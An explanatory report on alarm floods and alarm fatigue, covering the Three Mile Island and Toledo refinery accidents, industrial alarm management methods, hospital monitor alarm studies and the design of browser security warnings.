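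### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators could not remove enough heat from the reactor, so its cooling water became hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and the reactor core was severely damaged.

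More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, so the operators could not use it to see the order of events when they needed to.

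Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied the first 150 minutes of the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They built a full-scale model of the control room from photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. The room had about 750 alarm lights, neither grouped by function nor ranked by priority, and Malone and colleagues concluded that the lights were of no real use to the operators during that time. A new alarm flashed white among other white lights, and its sound did not indicate how urgent it was.

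Yet some important conditions had no alarm light, including the reactor's shutdown and the closed valves that were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. An operator discovered the blockage about eight minutes into the accident.

While designing the plant, the firm Burns and Roe had recognised the danger of too many alarms, but nobody resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to superiors about the control room, and the President's Commission found that the utility took no corrective action.

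### How much the alarms mattered

The alarm flood at Three Mile Island was a case of overload, not habituation. The operators reacted quickly to the first alarms, but within minutes they had more signals than they could sort. The flood came too fast for their reactions to fade through repetition.

Distrust did affect how the operators interpreted one reading, the temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve. The pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking, and the shift supervisor remembered seeing it at about 200°F (93°C). One emergency procedure listed that temperature as a sign that the relief valve was open. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F (141°C), but the operators attributed the heat to the leak and to the relief valve's brief, normal opening.

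Other causes probably mattered more than the alarms. A light on the panel went out when the control system sent the relief valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve moved. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve had closed. Their training had also taught them to keep the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, from filling completely. When the water level in the tank rose, they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone.

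Fewer alarms would not have corrected that mistake, because the operators were watching the pressurizer level and acting on what they had learned. They had spent only 5% of their training time in simulators, where they could have practised diagnosing such a fault. Malone and colleagues also found no evidence in the operators' interviews that distraction had significantly influenced their actions, although people may not remember how much a flood of alarms distracted them.

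The alarm flood may still have delayed the diagnosis. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm indicated high water in the sump under the reactor, a clear sign of a leak. Around ten minutes later, an operator heard about the water by telephone and confirmed it on the computer. But the operator did not know its source, and recommended switching off the sump pumps in case the water was radioactive. Even if the alarm flood hid the sump alarm, the crew failed to recognise the leak once they knew about the water.

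The President's Commission listed the control room among the factors that contributed to the accident, along with poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents. It thought the room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. It concluded that a few fairly cheap improvements could have made the accident much easier to manage.

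### Milford Haven and Toledo

Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the reverse of what happened at Three Mile Island. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and that their screens had no overview of the process. It also criticises poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

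The fire near Toledo, 28 years later, has a much more detailed alarm record. The trouble began in the morning, when one unit leaked and had an emergency shutdown. From 7 a.m. until the fire at 6:46 p.m., all but two of the ten-minute periods had at least ten alarms. The console, normally staffed by one operator, received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. During the night shift, which began at about 4:50 p.m., it received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes.

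At 5:41 p.m., an operator dealing with an overfull drum opened a valve to send naphtha, a flammable liquid, to another unit. A tower there overflowed, and naphtha ran into a second drum meant to hold fuel gas. This drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10. It was high-priority and had its own colour, but an operator did not radio the staff outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm went off for an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in that time. Workers then drained naphtha from the drum onto the ground, and the vapour ignited, killing two employees, who were brothers.

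The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes indicated high flow into the fuel gas drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. Engineers who review the most frequent alarms should therefore check what each one indicates before removing it as a nuisance.

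The Board concluded that the flood contributed to the deaths by overwhelming and distracting the operators. If they had identified the source of the liquid and closed the valve, they could have prevented the fire or made it less severe. But the refinery had also failed to install a safeguard it had identified, which would have closed the valve when the tower's level was high. It had a similar overflow in 2019 and did not prevent a repeat. An automatic valve would probably have protected better than a clearer alarm.

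Plants can also meet industry targets despite such floods. The American standard limits floods to about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month and still comply. EEMUA 191 has separate figures for the period after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system.

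The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended short-term targets to the publisher of the American standard and to the refinery. According to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the refinery now investigates whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. According to the summary, the refinery's alarm review has also significantly improved that console's performance, but it gives no figures, and only another major upset would really test the improvement.

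### Suppression by plant state

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that deadbands and short delays, which stop one alarm from repeating, would have made the Toledo flood more manageable. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms went off 765 times, and six of them accounted for nearly half the total. Even if each of the 203 had gone off only once, the operators would have received about 27 every ten minutes, so these measures could not have ended the flood. Reducing the load further means dealing with different alarms that have the same cause.

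One way to handle alarm floods is to suppress alarms according to the state of the plant. If a compressor has stopped, low pressure at its outlet is normal, so the control system can withhold the low-pressure alarm until the compressor restarts. In a version designed for floods, the system responds to a major event, such as a compressor trip, by withholding the alarms that engineers have listed in advance as its expected consequences. If a trip sets off 30 alarms and 26 are on the list, the operator gets the other four.

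Automatically suppressing alarms works only if the system has accurate information about the plant's state. Suppose the engineers at Three Mile Island had programmed the system to ignore a hot relief pipe for a while after the valve closed, because the pipe takes time to cool. If the rule had relied on the same signal as the light on the panel, it would have hidden evidence that the valve was open. A safer rule would use a measurement of the valve's position or the flow through it, and restore the alarm if the pipe did not cool as expected.

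The Toledo refinery already suppressed some alarms based on the plant's operating state, but it still had an alarm flood. The upset lasted all day and affected several units, so it may not have matched any state the engineers had prepared for. This case does not show how much worse the flood would have been without suppression. The refinery's 2023 alarm policy allows suppression during a flood only when the alarms are irrelevant to the operator and hiding them cannot create a hazard.

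The investigators judged these methods from accident records and did not test them on operators. In a better test, some crews would use one of the methods and others the ordinary alarms during the same simulated fault, and researchers would compare how long they took to find the cause. The test should also include a second, unrelated fault, to see whether the method hides it.

### Grouping dependent alarms

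Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. If five sensors can detect a problem with the same pump, the operator gets a single pump alarm and can open a list of the sensors that triggered it. Unlike suppression, grouping still gives the operator some sign of every alarm.

Malone and colleagues compared Three Mile Island with two plants designed at about the same time and found that the other two had fewer alarm lights. One of these, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, used summary alarms for systems that staff controlled from other areas. Malone and colleagues judged that reducing the information load in this way had not compromised safety, and that having fewer alarm lights probably helped operators recognise patterns. Their study was an expert comparison of control rooms and did not measure how well operators at the three plants handled the same fault.

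A group alarm can hide a second problem. If a failed sensor has already set it off, the operator may not notice when another sensor detects a real fault. Engineers can make the alarm sound again each time another sensor in the group is triggered, but this brings back some of the flood. They should also avoid grouping alarms that call for different actions, such as those for a worn bearing and a leak of flammable liquid, because the operator would have to open the list before knowing what to do.

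### Marking the first alarm

Some systems mark the first alarm in a group so that the operator can look for the cause there. This "first-out" marking leaves the other alarms visible and needs little interpretation, but it depends on accurate timing. A control system that reads its sensors once a second may not be able to determine which of two alarms within the same second came first.

The first alarm may also direct operators away from the most dangerous fault. The accident at Three Mile Island began with the pumps that supplied the steam generators, so marking the first alarm would probably have directed the operators to them. But the core was damaged because a relief valve stuck open seconds later, and no alarm indicated this.

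At Toledo, the alarm flood had been going on for more than ten hours when the operator opened the naphtha valve. The first alarm of the day did not help identify the new problem. The system would have had to detect that a separate chain of events had begun, which is hard when alarms from several units are mixed together.

### Shelving with a time limit

Shelving lets an operator suppress an alarm for a set time, for example when a sensor is broken or someone is already dealing with the condition.

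An operator at Toledo opened the valve on purpose and, as the tower filled with naphtha, shelved (temporarily suppressed) both of its high-level alarms. The operator presumably expected the level to rise, but none of the operators realised that the tower later overflowed. The refinery allowed some alarms to stay shelved for up to 12 hours, and the fire began 65 minutes after the valve opened.

A time limit on shelving an alarm should be shorter than the time the problem takes to become dangerous. If a tank will overflow in 20 minutes, a shelved level alarm should return early enough for someone to stop the flow. If the tank has two level alarms, the higher one could stay active while the lower is shelved, because it sounds only if the level has risen further. Some plants do not allow operators to shelve certain safety alarms. An alarm that returns during an alarm flood is easy to miss among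 hundreds of others, so a permanently visible list of shelved alarms may also help.

### Overview displays

An overview display shows the main quantities in a process together, so operators don't have to work out the plant's state from separate alarms. At Three Mile Island, the panel showed the reactor's pressure and temperature, but nothing directly showed that the cooling water was turning into steam at those values. A graph of temperature and pressure that marked the boiling point at each pressure would have made this much easier to see.

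For a tower or tank, the overview could compare liquid flowing in with liquid flowing out. If more goes in than comes out, liquid is accumulating, whatever the alarms indicate. The Toledo operators had no such display for the tower or the fuel gas drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended this kind of display to BP's Texas City refinery after a tower overflowed there in 2005, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers.

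An overview can also give a clear but false picture. One of the level sensors on the Toledo drum was calibrated for a different liquid, and its reading levelled off at around 67% while the drum was overflowing. An overview based on that sensor would have shown the drum about two-thirds full. Displaying both level sensors would have revealed that they disagreed.

None of these displays reduces the work of controlling an unstable plant. The Board also argued that shutting down the unit at Toledo, or circulating its contents without processing them, would probably have helped the operators cope. Shutdowns set off alarms too, so it makes sense to decide what should trigger a shutdown before an alarm flood makes the decision harder.

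### Detection and assistance with AI

Software that detects unusual combinations of readings might find a fault before the fault sets off a flood of alarms. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors against disturbances that imitated deliberate attacks, using a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely set each detector to give false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, so that a detector could not score well by raising more alarms.

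In the simulation, the conventional statistical detectors caught every case of six of the seven kinds of disturbance at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates were lower at the real facility, though the drop varied by detector, and the neural networks did worst. Both processes were running steadily when the disturbances began, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work during a plant-wide upset, when most readings are already unusual.

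Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that checked a plant once a second would use up 60% of an operator's daily alarm target.

Language models could instead help operators interpret the alarms they already have. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents for running chemical processes when equipment fails. Alarms go to a human operator or to the agents, which are meant to respond to the condition behind the alarms rather than treat each alarm as a separate problem.

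The Three Mile Island crew needed this kind of help, but an AI assistant would have had the same misleading light, and would have had to give more weight to the falling pressure and the hot pipe than to the light. The crew plausibly but wrongly attributed the water under the reactor to a leak in one of the steam generators. When they isolated that generator, the pressure in the reactor building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm the explanation. An assistant that offered the same explanation could have made them more confident in it. Trials on records of past upsets should therefore count how often an assistant names the wrong cause as well as how quickly it finds the right one.

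## Reducing hospital alarms and checking that it is safe

Hospitals can reduce alarms in many of the same ways as chemical plants, but patients vary more than tanks, so a heart-rate limit that suits one patient may miss an emergency in another. Many hospital projects have cut alarms by 40% or more. It is much harder to show that nurses then respond faster or that fewer patients come to harm.

### Unneeded monitoring, old electrodes and duplicate alarms

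The simplest change is to stop monitoring patients who don't need it. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), had staff at a children's hospital discuss the patients with the most alarms. The changes they agreed on most often were to stop monitoring (32%) or to monitor only while the child was asleep or unsupervised (24%).

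The risk of reducing alarms is that a patient gets worse and nobody notices. *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring* (McGrath, Perreard and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which patients whose hearts stopped while they were on a monitor or someone was with them were 2.4 times as likely to leave hospital alive as those who were alone and unmonitored. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the figure is a good reason to decide who needs a monitor by written criteria rather than by how often each patient's monitor sounds an alarm.

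Replacing electrodes takes more work but has less risk. An electrode's contact with the skin gets worse with time, and the resulting noise can trigger a false alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Cvach in which daily replacement reduced alarms per bed by 47% on one unit and 44% on another. The number of high-priority alarms did not change. Better contact improves the signal, so it can reduce false alarms without making the monitor miss real events.

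Removing electrodes can hurt, especially for children. Nurses at Cincinnati Children's Hospital soaked the electrodes before removing them and replaced them at bath time, at a cost of about a dollar per lead.

Duplicate alarms are also easy to reduce. When a patient's heart slows, the heart monitor and the oxygen sensor, which also measures pulse, may both sound an alarm. A hospital can silence one of them, but if the other sensor then comes loose, no alarm will sound for the slow heart. The silenced alarm should therefore turn back on whenever the other sensor loses its signal.

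At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues silenced alarms they judged clinically insignificant, standardized the default settings and required staff to respond to all significant alarms. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* reports that audible alarms on a heart unit fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week during a six-week pilot. With 28 monitored patients, that is about 450 alarms per patient per day before the change and about 50 after. Noise fell from 90 to 72 decibels, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). The hospital's head of clinical engineering also thought staff responded more to the remaining alarms, but that impression is much weaker evidence than timed responses would be.

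### Thresholds, delays and filters

*Monitor alarm fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) describes an early project on a 15-bed unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Staff changed the default settings, learned to adjust limits for each patient and made critical alarms easier to hear. Critical alarms fell by 43% from a baseline about a year earlier. The unit had started with one every 92 seconds, so staff still had one about every two minutes and 40 seconds.

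Default alarm thresholds often come from places with very different patients. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* explains that an alarm at 90% oxygen saturation makes sense in an operating room, where a patient can suddenly lose their airway and an expert is there to act. When hospitals began using the same threshold on general wards, it produced many false alarms because the patients moved more, and many true alarms for pauses in breathing during sleep that ended on their own.

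A short delay prevents alarms for brief dips like these. The monitor sounds an alarm only if the reading stays past the threshold for a set time.

McGrath and colleagues used more than 150,000 hours of recordings from a hospital in New England to estimate how the threshold and delay affect the number of low-oxygen alarms. With a threshold of 88% and no delay, there would be 74 alarms per patient per day of monitoring. Lowering the threshold to 80% would reduce that to about nine. Adding a 15-second delay would reduce it further, to 2.5, because most dips below 80% are shorter than that.

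*Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* gives similar estimates from 3,430 patients on general wards. These are the expected low-oxygen alarms per patient per day:

| Delay | Threshold 81% | 85% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Lowering the oxygen saturation threshold from 89% to 85% removes 83% of the alarms at a 20-second delay. Doubling the delay to 40 seconds removes only about 40% of them at either threshold. But at the lower threshold, no alarm sounds for a patient who stays at 86% for hours, whereas keeping the threshold at 89% and doubling the delay postpones that patient's alarm by 20 seconds.

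The best settings would remove alarms for brief dips in oxygen saturation and keep those for long ones. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested this on 962 intensive-care records in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*. Moving from a 90% threshold with a 15-second delay to an 88% threshold with a 25-second delay reduced alarms by 62%. For every 100 alarms at the first setting, about 71 were for dips that ended within a minute and 29 were for longer ones. The second setting produced 38 alarms, about ten for brief dips and 28 for longer ones. Nearly all of the reduction came from brief dips, although a dip that recovers within a minute is not always harmless.

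A 15-second delay is small compared with the time staff take to arrive, which had a median of 9.8 minutes on the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. It matters much more when a nurse is nearby and the patient's heart has stopped, so alarms for lethal rhythms should not have the same delay. A delay can also hide repeated short drops in oxygen. If the oxygen level of a patient on opioids dips for 14 seconds every few minutes, an alarm with a 15-second delay would never sound, even though the repeated dips may be a warning. A separate alarm for the number of dips per hour would catch them.

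These estimates come from applying new settings to old recordings, so they do not show what would have happened to the patients. The recordings used for *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* could not show which readings would have fallen further without treatment. The paper therefore describes its estimated reductions as maximums and the safety of the changes as debatable.

Machine-learning filters compare several signals before allowing an alarm to sound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alarms are false, and a filter withholds 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. Staff would hear 279 alarms, 99 of them true, so the share of alarms that are true would rise from 10% to 35%, but the filter would also withhold one true alarm. A hospital can test a filter by running it silently alongside the ordinary alarms and having clinicians check every alarm it would have withheld. *Faster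 clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018) reported that few of the many laboratory results on better alarm algorithms had reached hospitals.

### Limits for each patient

Loosening a hospital's default alarm limits reduces the number of alarms and concentrates the rest among fewer patients. In the records that Lansdowne and colleagues analysed, the 10% of patients with the most alarms accounted for 57% of all alarms at the tightest of four settings and 82% at the loosest. After changing its defaults, a hospital can therefore eliminate a large share of the remaining alarms by adjusting the limits for a handful of patients.

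These adjustments can quickly become outdated. Even at the tightest setting, 61% of three-hour periods had no low-oxygen alarm, and many patients who had a bad period had few other bad periods. If a nurse widens a limit during a bad night and nobody changes it back, the monitor may stay silent when the patient gets worse two days later. The new limit should expire after a set time, as shelved alarms do in industrial plants, and the monitor should return to its defaults for the next patient.

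Nurses also need permission to change alarm thresholds. Most Israeli hospitals have historically let only doctors do this, according to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The restriction gives a second person a chance to catch a dangerous setting, but it can also leave a nurse with a useless alarm until a doctor is free.

The 2018 trial by Bonafide and colleagues is the strongest test of adjusting alarms patient by patient. The researchers paired eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would change its daily safety meeting, or "huddle". On weekdays, the charge nurse in each chosen ward received a sheet listing the alarms and settings of up to four children who had the most serious alarms in the previous four hours, and staff discussed what to change.

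The wards with the new huddles had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the control wards, with a 95% confidence interval from seven fewer to six more. But the children whom staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than similar children they did not discuss. This second comparison is weaker because the coin tosses did not decide which children staff would discuss.

The two results are compatible. Each ward had about 17 patients on an average day, and staff discussed an average of 0.85 patients per day. If each discussion removed 97 alarms over the next day, the ward's average would fall by about five alarms per patient (0.85 × 97 ÷ 17), which is within the confidence interval. The discussions may have worked, but staff held too few of them to make a whole ward much quieter.

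The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. Alarms fell by 135 a day among the children staff discussed in huddles, but they also fell by 38 a day among the children nobody discussed. The researchers had chosen children who were having many alarms at the time, and such periods tend to pass. Without a comparison group, the whole drop of 135 would have looked like an effect of the huddles.

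### Sending alarms to the right person

Most hospital alarms sound for everyone nearby, though usually only one nurse needs to respond. McGrath and colleagues estimated what a nurse on a 25-bed unit would hear in a 12-hour shift:

| Settings | Alarms from the whole unit | Alarms from the nurse's five patients and five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90%, pulse outside 60–120, no delay | 1,972 | 789 |
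| Oxygen below 80%, pulse outside 50–140, 15-second delay | 25 | 10 |

Sending alarms to fewer people cuts each nurse's alarm load by 60%, which follows from the assumption that a nurse hears alarms from ten beds instead of 25. Changing the settings cuts it by almost 99%.

An alarm sent to one nurse needs a backup because that nurse may be in the middle of a procedure. At the hospital McGrath and colleagues studied, a low-oxygen alarm sounds at the bedside after 15 seconds. If it continues, the system pages the patient's nurse 15 seconds later and several other staff members a minute after that, 90 seconds after the problem began.

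Better information can also speed up responses without removing any alarms. McFarlane and colleagues had 16 nurses each look after five simulated patients, with and without a wearable device that let them see what an alarm meant without walking to the bedside. The device reduced the median response time to important alarms from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. McFarlane worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors, and the study did not test the device with real patients.

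### Alarm sounds

The sound of an alarm can also tell staff what is wrong, but the older standard sounds did this badly. The 2006 edition of the medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, offered a short melody for each type of alarm, such as heart, breathing or drug delivery. The melodies had the same rhythm and differed mainly in pitch. In *Learnability and discriminability of melodic medical equipment alarms* (Sanderson, Wee and Lacherez, 2006), 33 people without anaesthetic training practised the melodies in two sessions. Fewer than 30% could then identify every melody, and people with musical training did better.

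The 2020 revision added sounds that resemble what they represent, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem and rattling pills for drug delivery. In *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* (2017), Edworthy, Reid and colleagues compared several sets of new sounds with the melodies and found that people recognised sounds of this type best. McNeer, Horn and colleagues (2018) found that people also identified them more quickly in a simulated clinical setting.

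Alarm sounds that are easier to recognise could let a nurse identify the kind of alarm without looking at a monitor. They would not reduce the number of false alarms, though, and staff could become habituated to these sounds too.

### Fewer alarms, faster responses and safer patients

Many studies have found that hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but most of them compare a single unit before and after a change. *A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (Dandoy, Davies and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the largest reductions, on a 24-bed bone marrow transplant unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. Staff set alarm limits by age, replaced electrodes daily, reviewed each child's settings and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it. They also increased the delay on the oxygen alarm from five to ten seconds. Between January and November 2013, median compliance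 with these steps rose from 38% to 95%, and the median number of alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day. It is more plausible that the programme caused the fall because alarms fell as compliance rose, but the study had no comparison unit and can't show which step mattered most.

Other projects achieved less. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default alarm settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, reviewed 17 studies, only one of them a randomized trial. Twelve reported less alarm fatigue, but the reduction was statistically significant in only three studies. Three of the 17 found more alarms after the change.

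Fewer studies measure how staff respond. Yousefinya and colleagues observed 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a series of alarm workshops. False alarms fell by 54%, and the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 39% to 47%. But the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, while true alarms rose from 142 to 267. The share rose because there were fewer alarms to answer, as in the simulator study by Shanmugham and colleagues.

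None of these projects showed that fewer patients died or suffered harm. Many report seeing no harm from the change, which is a much weaker finding.

### When harm is rare

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which widening the alarm limits for heart and breathing measurements reduced nonactionable alarms by 43% "without compromising patient safety". The review does not give enough detail to judge the safety claim, which only a study with a very large number of patients could support.

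Suppose new settings cause staff to miss an emergency in 1% of patients. The chance that a study of 300 patients would include no missed emergency is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A study that finds no missed emergencies among 300 patients can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In a hospital that monitors 20,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 missed emergencies a year. In general, when a study of n patients finds no missed emergencies, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 patients without a missed emergency.

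If a study has a comparison group, only the patients who received the intervention count when estimating how often it leads to missed emergencies. *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017) included 300 children in intensive care, but some of them were controls. If 150 had been in the huddle group and none had a missed emergency, that would rule out only missed-emergency rates above about 2%.

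The calculation also assumes that researchers would notice every missed emergency. Boston Medical Center had no incident reports involving heart alarms after its project, but staff can report only the problems they notice. In the Philadelphia trial, researchers checked the hospital's emergency-team records themselves every week and found no calls for a cardiac or respiratory arrest among the children staff had discussed. They also reviewed 26 calls for urgent help and judged that none had resulted from the changes. These findings are reassuring, but arrests are so rare on children's wards that there might have been none even if the changes had doubled the risk.

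After changing its alarms, a hospital should look for signs of danger that are more common than deaths. It can record how long patients spend with very low oxygen before someone arrives, and how quickly staff respond to alarms that need action. *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* (2017) describes new heart-rate and breathing limits on a children's ward and also tracks missed calls to the emergency team.

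After the change, monitors can keep recording the alarms that the old settings would have triggered, without sounding them. A reviewer can then check, for each emergency, whether the old settings would have given an earlier warning, and how much earlier. Even one case in which they would have warned staff 20 minutes earlier is important evidence about the change's safety. Staff should agree in advance on what would make them reverse the change, and keep checking after the project ends, since a unit may later take sicker patients or lose experienced nurses.

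### The National Patient Safety Goal

In 2014 the Joint Commission began requiring the hospitals it accredits to manage their alarms. Its *Alarm system safety* (2013) sets out this requirement, a National Patient Safety Goal, in two phases. Leaders had to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014 and identify the most important alarms to manage by the end of that year. By January 2016, hospitals had to train staff and have policies on suitable alarm settings, when staff could change or disable an alarm, and who had the authority to do so. The goal set no limit on the number of alarms or how long staff could take to respond.

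The Commission had set an earlier goal on alarms in 2003 and 2004, covering maintenance, settings and whether staff could hear them. It retired the goal in 2005 because it thought the issue had received enough attention. In a survey it ran in 2012, 70% of respondents believed that alarms were effectively managed, but fewer than half had an organization-wide process for managing them.

The effect of the 2014 goal is hard to determine because it applied to all accredited hospitals at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. The Philadelphia trial spanned the second deadline, and alarms on its four control wards rose from 77 to 85 per patient per day. But the trial covered only one hospital, which may have made its main changes earlier, and better policies could improve responses to alarms without reducing their number.

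On 1 January 2026 the Joint Commission replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with National Performance Goals, which introduced no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) still require hospitals to identify their most important alarms and to have policies for managing them. The alarm goal no longer includes the separate requirements on leadership and staff training, and it still does not require hospitals to measure how quickly staff respond.

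## Designing on-screen warnings that people still read

A pop-up warning blocks the screen until somebody responds, so software can record every response. These records show what people clicked, but not whether they read the warning first. Researchers have closely studied security warnings in web browsers and the alerts that doctors see when they prescribe drugs.

### What people do when a browser warns them

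Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed about 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, from people who had agreed to share their usage data. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to steal passwords) | 9% | 18% |
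| Certificate error (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33% | 70% |

Earlier laboratory studies suggested that most people ignore browser warnings. But in one of them, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were true. A certificate error can mean that an attacker has intercepted the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the certificate incorrectly. People therefore had more reason to distrust certificate warnings, and in both browsers they clicked through far more of them.

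The click-through rate was twice as high in Chrome as in Firefox. One likely reason is that Firefox remembered which sites a person had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site but visits a second one nine times. In Firefox this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

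Chrome also blocked access completely when certain important sites, such as PayPal, had certificate errors. People might have obeyed warnings about those sites, so leaving them out could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a police officer and the word "untrusted". Because the browsers differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from the comparison how much any one difference mattered.

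### Making the safe choice easier

Google's later experiment on Chrome's certificate warning is better evidence that design matters. The new version had a prominent "Back to safety" button and hid the link to the site under "Advanced", according to SecurityWeek. The share of people who stayed away from the site rose from 31% to 58% in the experiment, and from 37% to 62% after Google released the new warning to everyone.

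The team also simplified the text, but that probably contributed little. Felt, who led the work, presented results for three versions, each shown more than 4,000 times. The versions kept 30.9%, 32.1% and 58.3% of people away, and Felt concluded that "opinionated design works where text fails". Opinionated design uses visual cues to promote one choice.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Improving SSL Warnings* that they failed to produce a warning that people understood well. Some people may have left only because they did not notice the "Advanced" button. Missing the button protects people during an attack, but it keeps them from a legitimate site when the warning is false.

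A prominent button for the safe choice can work even on people who do not read the warning, so its effect may last longer than the effect of new wording. But the published percentages compare all users before and after the change, and do not show whether the same person's response fades after 20 warnings.

The evidence for explaining the danger is weaker. In 2013, Chrome's certificate warnings described the specific error in their main text, and people clicked through 57% of warnings about expired certificates but 82% of those about an unrecognised issuer. Firefox gave these details only in a later confirmation box, where people accepted 78–88% whatever the error. This suggests that some Chrome users read the description. But regular visitors to a site expect an issuer error, because it appears at every visit, while an expired certificate may surprise them. People clicked "Help me understand"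 on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so anything they need for the decision has to be in the main text.

### Warnings that change their appearance

Akhawe and Felt found that people dismissed the most common certificate error fastest, about half of the time within 1.7 seconds, and took this as a sign of fatigue. But these people could also have been returning to a site they already knew was safe. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation more directly by scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eye movements for half an hour a day over five days.

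Each day, the participants saw 20 warnings four times unchanged. They also saw 20 others in four versions each, with an added symbol, a red background, a wiggle or a zoom. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated, and in several other areas it fell less for the changing warnings. Eye movements showed the same pattern. People's attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the week's decline.

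Paying less attention to a warning does not have to lead to worse decisions, because someone who recognises it may need fewer glances to respond correctly. Vance and colleagues measured behaviour in a second experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from what they believed was an independent app store. They had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They saw about five permission warnings each weekday, and more than a third of these included a forbidden permission.

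At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. Both groups' warnings stated the consequence plainly, so clear wording did not prevent the decline.

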